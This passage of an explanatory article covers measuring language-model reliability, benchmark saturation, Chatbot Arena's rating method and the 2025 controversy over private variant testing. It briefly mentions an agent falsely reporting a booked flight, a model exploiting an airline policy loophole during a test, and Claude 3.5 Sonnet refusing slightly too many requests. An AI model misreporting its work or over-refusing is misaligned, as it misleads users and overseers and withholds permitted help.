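# Measuring how reliably language models perform in production

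## What a ranking leaves out about a system in use

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer, a summary, code or instructions to another program. Companies build these models into search engines, coding assistants and customer-service desks, and anyone choosing a model for such a product wants to know how good the candidates are. Most people start with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon to measure, a task that stands in for it and a metric that turns the answers into a number. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models,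 either by benchmark score or by users' votes between pairs of answers.

People rarely use a model on its own. A customer typing into an airline's chat window is using a deployed system, which consists of the model, the airline's instructions, the tools the model can use (a bookings database, a function that issues refunds), the software that connects them, and the servers underneath. Engineers say a system is "in production" once real users are using it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, calls the connecting software an "agent harness"; other writers call it a scaffold. An agent is a model that works through several steps with tools, and Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together.

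A leaderboard helps compare models' general capability, which is what they can do at least some of the time under test conditions. People often confuse this with reliability, which is how consistently and predictably a system does a particular job and how limited the harm is when it fails. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards institute NIST, quotes a general engineering definition of reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. A model that solves a hard tax problem on one attempt in five is capable of solving it but too unreliable for an accountant to use on a client's file. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

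### From a test score to a job

Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark and a retailer wants to use it for customer service. The retailer can expect 90% there only if its customers write the sort of thing the benchmark contains. Test-makers rarely aim for that. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 27% drew at least some of their items from whatever data was easy to get. One of their examples is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show how a model will do with awkward numbers. The review stops at 2024, before most of the current tests for agents, but the newer tests have a similar problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research group METR, describes a suite of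 software tasks used to measure the length of the jobs AI agents can finish. Every task is self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. METR calls these tasks "cleaner" than real work, and found that agents did worse on messier ones.

Customers leave out the order number, ask two things at once and write the way they talk. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed in Brodsky's *Beyond the leaderboard* on IBM's website, has found that models frequently fail when users write in dialect or informal language. It is hard to say how large the gap between test and use gets. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with the lengths OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times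 too long for Google. Because this compares a projection with two companies' in-house figures, the direction of the gap is more believable than its exact size.

The retailer's system would also have to be the one that somebody tested, and it almost never is. ARC Prize runs a benchmark of small puzzle games in which an agent gets no instructions and must work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's September 2026 model in two harnesses. One let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep; the other also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. At the same effort setting, the model scored 54.8% with the notes and 99.9% with the preserved reasoning. (Its best score with the notes alone, at a higher setting, was 62.7%.)

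The harness can also change which model scores higher. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data behind published scientific papers and asked them to reproduce the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 94.9% of the 39 tasks right in OpenAI's own Codex harness and 51.3% in a harness called CORE-Agent. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 100% in CORE-Agent, so someone who saw only that comparison would have thought it nearly twice as good. In a third harness, OpenCode, GPT-5.4 got one more task right than Opus 4.6, though at a higher effort setting. A business that writes its own instructions and connects its own tools has built another harness, which no leaderboard covers.

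### Two systems that both score 90%

Even a test on the right inputs with the right system would usually end in an average, which hides differences in performance between whole fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped the overall index of the research group Epoch AI, with 166 points against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. The effect can be worse within a single job.

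A furniture retailer gets 10,000 customer requests a month and tries out two systems, Harbour and Quill. Both handle 90% of a large sample of past requests correctly. Harbour always fails on requests about orders paid for with a gift card, which make up 10% of the total, and gets everything else right. Quill gets one request in ten wrong, with no pattern. It may mishandle a delivery query today and handle the identical query correctly tomorrow.

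A system has some chance p of handling a given request correctly. The 90% figure estimates the average of p over all requests. For Harbour, p is 0 on gift-card requests and 1 on all others, while for Quill it is 0.9 on every request. The averages match, but what the retailer can do about the errors depends on the values of p for individual requests.

The retailer's records show how each customer paid, so a simple rule can send every gift-card order to staff instead of Harbour. Staff then handle 1,000 requests a month, Harbour handles 9,000, and no errors remain. With the same rule, Quill still gets 900 of its 9,000 requests wrong. A better rule wouldn't help, because nothing about a request shows that Quill will fail on it. If the retailer refers a share r of requests to staff, Quill still makes 1,000 × (1 − r) errors. To get down to 100 errors a month, the retailer would have to refer 90%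 of requests to staff, leaving Quill to handle only 1,000.

The researchers at Princeton University also distinguish failures on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks, which permit a targeted fix, from failures that vary from run to run, which do not. The second claim is a little too strong, because the retailer could run Quill twice on every request and call in staff whenever the two answers disagree. If the errors are independent, both runs are right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so staff see about 18% of requests and at most 100 bad answers a month go undetected. But the retailer would pay for every request twice, have to hold back every refund until both answers are in, and rely on the errors being independent, which it hasn't checked.

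Harbour's rule has weaknesses too. Somebody first has to find the gift-card pattern by reading individual failures instead of the total. The mix of requests can also change. If gift cards account for 30% of requests after Christmas, Harbour without the rule drops from 90% to 70%, even though the system itself is unchanged. With the rule, errors stay at zero, but the staff's workload triples.

Real systems sit somewhere between the two. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on the older model GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of its failures were like Harbour's and others were like Quill's, and you can't tell them apart from a single run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on a set of very hard mathematics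 problems. The model solved six problems each time, for a score of 13%, but only four of them were the same in both runs. Epoch AI used a slightly different setup for each run, so chance may not explain all of the difference. Still, anyone who saw only the two scores would have thought nothing had changed. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

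A ranking also leaves out the cost of each error. A benchmark normally counts every failure equally, whether the agent returned its results in the wrong format or deleted a company's live database (both examples come from the Princeton University comment). If the furniture retailer has a thousand ordinary mistakes a month and each takes $5 of staff time to fix, they cost $5,000. If ten of the thousand instead each send a $2,000 refund to the wrong person, the total is nearly $25,000, and the score is still 90%. Who catches the errors also matters. The Princeton researchers suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person but inadequate for one that works alone.

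### Why the question became pressing by 2026

For years, benchmarks at least separated the leading models, however loosely the scores related to a buyer's own work. By 2026 many no longer did. FrontierMath, for example, is a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI added Tier 4, the most difficult part, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The two scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 others. But 31 of the 43 problems now in the set were not corrected, so bad questions can explain only a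 small part of the increase.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observed. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, the range the paper labels high or very high. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

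That count of 29 depends on a judgement about how to compute the standard error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute it as if a test had only the square root of its real number of questions. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 93%, the index is about 0.93 (very high) with the square root and about 0.24 (low) with all 400 questions. When they switched between the two methods, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though the order of the benchmarks barely changed. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the number of benchmarks counted as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues also stress that saturation can be good news, because if the test was valid, models have mastered the task.

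The usual response is to retire the test and write a harder one. Nadgir and colleagues think this serves model developers much better than it serves people trying to find out how well an agent does a real task. Epoch AI's next test supports this view. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five models $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. This tests research mathematics well, but a furniture retailer learns no more from the 3% than from the 97.6%. Tests that use long software tasks have also reached a limit. In May 2026 METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure agents on tasks beyond 16 hours of human work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities that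 matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

Models have also begun to take actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises a model that fills in online forms and updates customer records. A person can catch a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but when an agent issues a wrong refund, the money has already gone. Mistakes also build up over a long task. If each of 20 steps independently goes right 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 82% of the time. The agent's own account is poor evidence of what happened. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tells a customer the flight is booked, and says to check whether the reservation exists in the database. In another of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a test. The grader marked this as a failure. Anthropic thought it was the better outcome for the customer, though an airline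 might well consider it a failure too.

### What general rankings are still good for

A ranking can still help a business decide which models to try first, since no business can build and test a full system around every model on the market. A model that never completes a kind of task in testing is unlikely to do it reliably in production. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* makes roughly the same point, that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

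Published indexes work reasonably well for drawing up a shortlist, provided nobody reads much into the exact order at the top. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put that model five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index, in the same month that Epoch AI's index put it two points ahead. A buyer who consulted either index would have shortlisted both models. Artificial Analysis also reports prices, which differed widely. On its index for coding agents, GPT-6 Astra matched the older Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task.

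Rankings are even more useful for following progress. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing partly on the mathematician Terence Tao, point out that announcements of AI successes tend to leave out the failures, the cost and the human help. In a controlled benchmark, every model gets the same problems and the same disclosed budget, works without human help, and has all its results reported. Such testing showed that Tier 4 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in 14 months. But it is weak evidence of how well a model will do a particular job in a particular office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the top two on its own index, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

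## How votes between two answers become a ranking

A benchmark like FrontierMath needs an answer key, and if its questions don't change, they eventually become too easy for new models. Researchers were working on both problems before most people had used a chatbot, and their solution was to involve far more people in the testing. At first those people wrote the questions, and from 2023 they also voted on which of two answers was better.

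### Crowdsourced testing up to 2024

Dynabench, a website for writing test questions, was created because models were quickly saturating existing tests. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) noted in *Dynabench* that models had saturated GLUE, a popular set of language tests, within a year and had overtaken humans on its successor, yet still failed on simple examples. On Dynabench, a person writes an example meant to fool a current model, and other people check that the example is valid. Researchers then train a stronger model and start another round. Models that scored over 90% on older tests of whether one sentence follows from another scored no higher than 50% on later rounds of examples collected this way.

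Examples like these show how a model fails, but not how often it fails on ordinary requests. Kiela and colleagues accepted this because they thought the worst case was more interesting than the average one. Fooling the models also became difficult, and in the later rounds of one project, crowd workers succeeded less than one time in ten. Users had contributed more than 500,000 examples to the platform by the time MLCommons, an engineering consortium, took over its development.

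BIG-bench collected tasks from several hundred researchers to address the narrowness of tests written by a single team, but it was still a fixed set of questions. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, list it with other static benchmarks. They criticize such tests because the questions are rarely open-ended and can leak into training data over time, and because many complex tasks have no single right answer to score against.

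LMSYS, a research group with members from several universities, opened Chatbot Arena in spring 2023 to fix all of these problems. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) explained in the launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena*, that they asked visitors to compare two answers because it is very hard to write a program that grades open-ended answers. Their first table ranked nine models on 4,700 votes. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. It has since become a company, now called Arena.

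Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers also built benchmarks in which GPT-4 judges the answers. Two of these are MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups, and AlpacaEval, a set of instructions. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed MT-Bench scores next to the ratings from human votes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong model graders agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

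These tests solved the cost problem by going back to fixed questions. Chiang and colleagues found that questions taken from Arena separated the best proprietary models from the best open ones more clearly than MT-Bench did. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a successor, built from 500 hard Arena prompts, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from another version of GPT-4. A later version of AlpacaEval corrects for the length of answers. Model graders also make errors, and *Style Outweighs Substance* found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures.

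### From one vote to a rating

Suppose a visitor to Arena asks for a letter demanding a refund for a sofa that arrived with a broken leg. The site picks two models and shows their letters side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor can ask for changes, and both models reply again. The visitor then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, and later votes on the same pair of answers don't count.

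Arena filters votes before it computes the ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, limits on repeated prompts remove around 10% of votes, and a filter for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity removes just under 4%. Another filter excludes people whose voting looks arbitrary.

At first the site used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. After each contest, a model's rating changes from R to R + K(S − E), where S is its actual score (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), E is the score predicted from the two ratings, and K sets the size of the step. Recent results therefore count for more. That makes sense for a chess player who is improving, but most of the models on the site never changed. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the ratings at once to the whole record of votes, so that the order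 of the votes makes no difference. On the scale that Arena uses, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. To fit the ratings, a program searches for the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models this is easy. If A wins 60 votes out of 100, the odds are 1.5 to one, and A's lead is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. With many models the fit also links pairs that have never met, through the opponents they share.

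The formula assumes that a model's strength stays fixed, so LMSYS began to rate dated versions separately. GPT-4's March 2023 version scored 1201 and its June version scored 1152, although LMSYS could not rule out that the voters or their prompts had changed in between.

The formula also assumes that a single number can describe each model. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, it predicts that A beats C in 69%, regardless of what each model is good at. Real votes may not fit that prediction. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the open model Llama-2-70b-chat on small sets of prompts from different topics, with a newer GPT-4 as the grader. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. An overall rating blends results like these according to how often visitors ask about each topic. Chiang and colleagues point out that the statistical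 methods still work when the formula is only roughly true. The rating is then a best-fitting summary, and the predicted win rate for a particular pair can be off.

### What an 18-point lead is worth

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the Arena text ranking for the week that ended on 6 September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was twelfth with 1489. Putting the 18-point gap into the formula gives

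1 / (1 + 10^(−18/400)) ≈ 0.526

So out of 1,000 votes between the two, with ties counted as halves, Fable 5 should win about 526 and Kimi K3 about 474.

Each rating comes with a confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance in which votes came in. LMArena, as the company was then called, published ranking code whose example uses 95% intervals, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Fable 5, with 27,189 votes, had an interval of 1502 to 1512, and Kimi K3, with 18,090, had one of 1484 to 1494. Since the intervals don't overlap, Fable 5's lead is probably not due to luck. More votes make the interval narrower. The newer Claude Fable 5.1, in third place, had only 2,906 votes, and its interval was plus or minus 11 points, compared with plus or minus 5 for the other two.

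Since November 2025, Arena has also published the range of ranks each model could hold. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Based on the rounded figures in the September table, Fable 5 could be anywhere from first to at least sixth, and Kimi K3 could be as high as fifth. Arena considers two models tied if their ranges overlap, so these two were tied despite being listed first and twelfth, even though the votes do distinguish them when you compare the two directly.

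None of this helps a buyer much. Nearly half the voters would prefer the model in twelfth place, and a buyer running the same kind of blind comparison would need roughly 1,400 votes to bring the margin of error down to the size of the gap. The order also depends on the kind of work. In the same week's ranking for building web pages, Kimi K3 had 1674 points and Fable 5 had 1629, so voters should prefer Kimi K3 about 56% of the time. Kimi K3 was also much cheaper, at $3 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $15 per million of output, against $10 and $50 for Fable 5. And 52.6% is only a rate of preference, so both models might handle 99% of a shop's refund requests correctly, or both might handle only half of them correctly.

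### Adjusting for length and formatting

In mid-2024 OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked far higher on Arena than most people expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the model's contests, especially those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

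That August, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced "style control". They added terms for style to the Bradley–Terry fit:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ·z))

Here a and b are the two models' strengths on a different scale (one unit is about 174 Arena points), z is a list of differences in style between the two answers, and γ holds the weight of each difference. The program estimates the strengths and weights together from the votes. One entry in z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The other entries cover headings, bold text and lists.

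Length mattered most, and formatting mattered much less. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

An adjusted rating estimates how often voters would choose a model if both answers had the same length and formatting. If a ranking uses it, a figure like 52.6% refers to that hypothetical comparison. The estimate comes from past votes, not from an experiment that deliberately varied length. Li and colleagues warn that length may correlate with real quality. For example, a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and may also make it more likely to be right, in which case the adjustment removes credit for a better answer. The adjustment also doesn't account for Claude's refusals, because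 none of the original terms measures them.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added correction terms for emoji and emotional tone. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests partway through. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so it added a term for each bias. For its search ranking, Arena went back to the unadjusted fit in August 2025, after noticing that style affected those votes differently. Corrections of this kind can only deal with biases that somebody has spotted and found a way to measure from the answers, and false statements can't be counted the way headings can.

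### The case for voting

Visitors to Arena write their own questions, so a company can't train a model on new ones in advance, as it can on past exam questions. Zhang's *LMArena*, a profile from an investment firm, reports that about 75% of each day's prompts were new in December 2024. Arena also has no answer key that could leak, so developers can't memorise the answers. They can still learn what voters like, and Zhang describes how they test unreleased models privately on the site.

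Voting also works for the many requests that have no right answer, like the letter about the sofa. Arena's prompts are varied. Chiang and colleagues sorted them by topic into 600 clusters, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest held only 1% of the total. The prompts were in more than 100 languages, though 77% were in English. Researchers have copied the format for other kinds of work, and *DSArena* (2026) lists versions for code completion and scientific questions alongside its own for data analysis.

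Anonymous visitors are also fairly good judges. Chiang and colleagues gave a sample of Arena contests to graduate students at Berkeley, who spent three to five minutes on each and checked facts with a search engine. These experts agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. They agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time, so a large part of the disagreement was over taste, which more expertise wouldn't remove. This is good evidence that votes measure what people prefer in a chat window. The evidence doesn't extend far beyond chat, because Chiang and colleagues expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers, and warned that chat prompts might not resemble production use.

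### What voters miss

Suppose that one of the two letters about the sofa cites a legal deadline that doesn't exist. The visitor isn't a lawyer, likes the confident tone and votes for it. Chiang and colleagues think that overlooked errors like this explain most of the gap between how often experts agreed with voters and how often they agreed with each other. Overlooking errors also affects the ratings. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of its contests against the much weaker Llama-2-13b when Arena's voters judged them, and 87% and 89% when the two experts did. On the 400-point scale, that is a lead of about 250 points with the voters and 330 to 370 with the experts. The sample was small, but it suggests that a weak model gets a higher rating when nobody checks its facts.

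In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested this with answers they had deliberately spoiled in different ways. Judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A judge can spot a grammatical mistake just by reading the answer, but has to know or look up the correct date to notice a false one.

Some failures aren't there to notice yet. The visitor votes within minutes of reading the letter, and may wait weeks to find out whether the shop pays. Computer code can run perfectly in a demonstration and break the first time two customers place an order at once. (Arena's newer ranking of agents also records behaviour such as retries and file downloads.)

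A vote for A has the same effect on the ratings whether B was unusable or only a bit dull. The ratings also can't show whether either model is good enough, because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave every predicted win rate unchanged.

Of the furniture retailer's two systems, Harbour always fails on gift-card requests, which make up a tenth of the total, and Quill fails on a random tenth of all requests. Suppose voters compare the two on the retailer's requests and notice every error. Harbour alone is right on 9% of requests and Quill alone on another 9%, so those votes cancel out. Both are wrong on 1%. On the remaining 81% both are right, so voters choose by tone. If 60% of them prefer Quill's tone, Quill wins 57.6% of all the votes and Harbour 41.4%. Leaving aside the 1% where both are wrong, that gives Quill a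 lead of about 57 points, three times the gap between first and twelfth place in September, even though the retailer could eliminate Harbour's errors, but not Quill's, with a simple rule.

The "both are bad" button records whether an answer was acceptable, but its meaning has shifted over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17% of all votes in the study, and for the same pair their share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the rise was 1.9 points a month, while the stronger model's share of votes with a winner showed no trend.

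Harder questions do not seem to explain the rise. Chen and colleagues could not see the prompts, but they had labels for language, topic and difficulty, and adjusting for these hardly changed the result. The rise also appeared when they compared votes from the same internet address on the same pair of models more than a month apart, although only 1,292 addresses qualified. They conclude that better models had raised people's standards. Across the whole site, a typical model from August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, but voters rejected both answers 20.6% of the time, about as often as before (19.4%).

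A company that tracks its own users' complaints could have the same problem and see a decline in a system that hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues found that the drift was about the same for all models, so it can be corrected. They estimated each month's drift from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracted it from the results for the model they were studying. This reduced the average rise from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

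## Why vote-based rankings lost authority

Statistical corrections for length and formatting assume that a company sends Arena a model, waits for the votes and accepts the result. In April 2025 outsiders learned that some companies had much more control over their scores. Early that month Meta promoted a new model with a rating that belonged to a different version. Three weeks later researchers published an audit of Arena showing that companies could test many versions in private and publish only one score.

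### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, it appeared in second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software developer Simon Willison reported this ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then had to correct himself because Meta's announcement attributed the rating of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

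Arena responded within days, saying that Meta had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). A Meta spokesperson answered that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" (The Verge Today, *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*). When Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company, he said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

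Anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second therefore got a different model. The fall to 32nd makes that model look worse than it was, though. The Decoder pointed out that the gaps between neighbouring models were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, the downloadable Maverick ranked 15th out of 101 models at its release on Epoch's index, which uses benchmarks instead of votes. The downloadable model was respectable, and a version tuned to please voters could reach second place on Arena.

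### Testing in private

The audit, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the end of April. It examined 243 models from 42 providers, using records of about two million contests, most of them public. To catch unreleased models, the researchers also collected 5,800 random contests from the site between January and March 2025. Many of them work at Cohere, which competes with the companies it was auditing. They began the audit after noticing that one of Cohere's open models was appearing in fewer contests than proprietary models.

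*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena's main site in the month before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on its ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main site, the startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. After a private test, Arena told the company the score and removed the model. The company could then release the version with the best score without mentioning the others. The paper's conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants later made one model public, which ranked second.

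Singh and colleagues suspect the practice began earlier. On 14 November 2024 a Gemini model took first place. An OpenAI model overtook it on the 20th, and a different Gemini model took the lead on the 21st. A week is too short to develop a new model, so Google was probably testing several at once.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company sends Arena several identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1200. Each copy gets different prompts and voters, so each measured score is slightly off. For simplicity, assume each score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low.

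One copy scores 1200 on average, so a company that submits one copy gains nothing. If it submits two and publishes the better score, it gets 1210 unless both come out low, which happens one time in four. The average is then

¾ × 1210 + ¼ × 1190 = 1205

With N copies, the average published score is 1200 + 10 × (1 − 2/2^N), which is about 1209 for five copies. The copies are all the same model and each score is unbiased, so the error comes from choosing which score to publish.

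Real errors roughly follow a bell curve, so the gain keeps growing with N, but more and more slowly. Claude Fable 5.1 had 2,906 votes and an interval of plus or minus 11 points, which means its errors had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. At that number of votes, chance alone would make the best score of two copies about 3 points too high on average (0.56 standard deviations), the best of ten about 9 points (1.54), the best of 27 about 11 points (about 2) and the best of 50 about 13 points (about 2.25).

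Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. Those scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

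### How much companies gained

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena (renamed Arena in January 2026), disputed the size of the effect. It argued that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, because with intervals of about plus or minus 21 points, two identical models should end up about 12 points apart on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the better of two scores is exploiting that noise.

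LMArena's reply made a stronger case against the simulations. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 and recorded the best score as the number of variants grew. They report two inconsistent results, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and a gain of about 50 from twenty. LMArena objected that any such number depends on the assumed spread of the variants' scores, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from twenty requires about 27. Both are far larger than the noise in a score based on 3,000 votes.

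LMArena estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would produce a gain of about 11 points, close to the 13 points worked out above. It called this gain minimal. An 11-point lead does reflect only a slight preference, with the leading model winning 51.6% of votes, but it can make a substantial difference in rank because only 18 points separated first place from twelfth in September 2026.

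LMArena also argued, correctly, that the gain fades as new votes come in after release, but it fades slowly. If the 3,000 selected votes stay in the total, adding 2,000 unselected votes reduces an 11-point gain to 6.6 points. Reducing it to about one point takes 27,000 unselected votes.

Larger gains require variants that really differ, as the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B may have. LMArena considered testing such variants a benefit because it helped companies find their best models, and when the variants do differ, the published rating describes the released model fairly. The remaining problem is unequal access. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues showed that a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer gets to test several variants. Choosing the highest Arena score among 27 variants also identifies only the one voters like most, which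 isn't necessarily the best model.

### Who was allowed to test

Singh and colleagues said that private testing of many model variants was an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on 1 March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

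The rules LMSYS (2024) published that March allow anonymous tests of unreleased models. But LMArena also promised in its reply to "explicitly state" in future that companies could test several variants, so it evidently hadn't done so before. Cohere's tests are also weak evidence of equal access, because at least four of them were part of the audit.

LMArena's first response, on social media, had stressed that the site publishes only the score of the model a company releases. This disappointed Willison. A company that submits dozens of models and releases the top scorer is still choosing its own score, and the unpublished low scores would have helped the public judge how good the company is at building models.

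### Unequal shares of the votes

Arena also decides how often each model appears. In early 2025, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of contests on its busiest day, while the highest daily share for any Reka model was 3.3%. Over the whole period, Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

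Appearing more often in Arena helps a company mainly by giving it more data, because a company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it. Companies whose models run on somebody else's servers could request only 20% of the data on those models. Unequal numbers of contests don't in themselves bias the Bradley–Terry fit.

LMArena objected that the audit put open models at only 8.8% of the total, when the official statistics showed 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how each side defines "open". Singh and colleagues use "open-source" only for models whose developers release more than the weights, and put those at 8.9%. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models brings the share to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also explained that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who makes them, because visitors prefer those models. This is sensible for a popular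 website, but it gives more data to companies that are already ahead.

Does the data help? To find out, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, with a version of GPT-4o as the judge and Llama-3.1-8B as the opponent:

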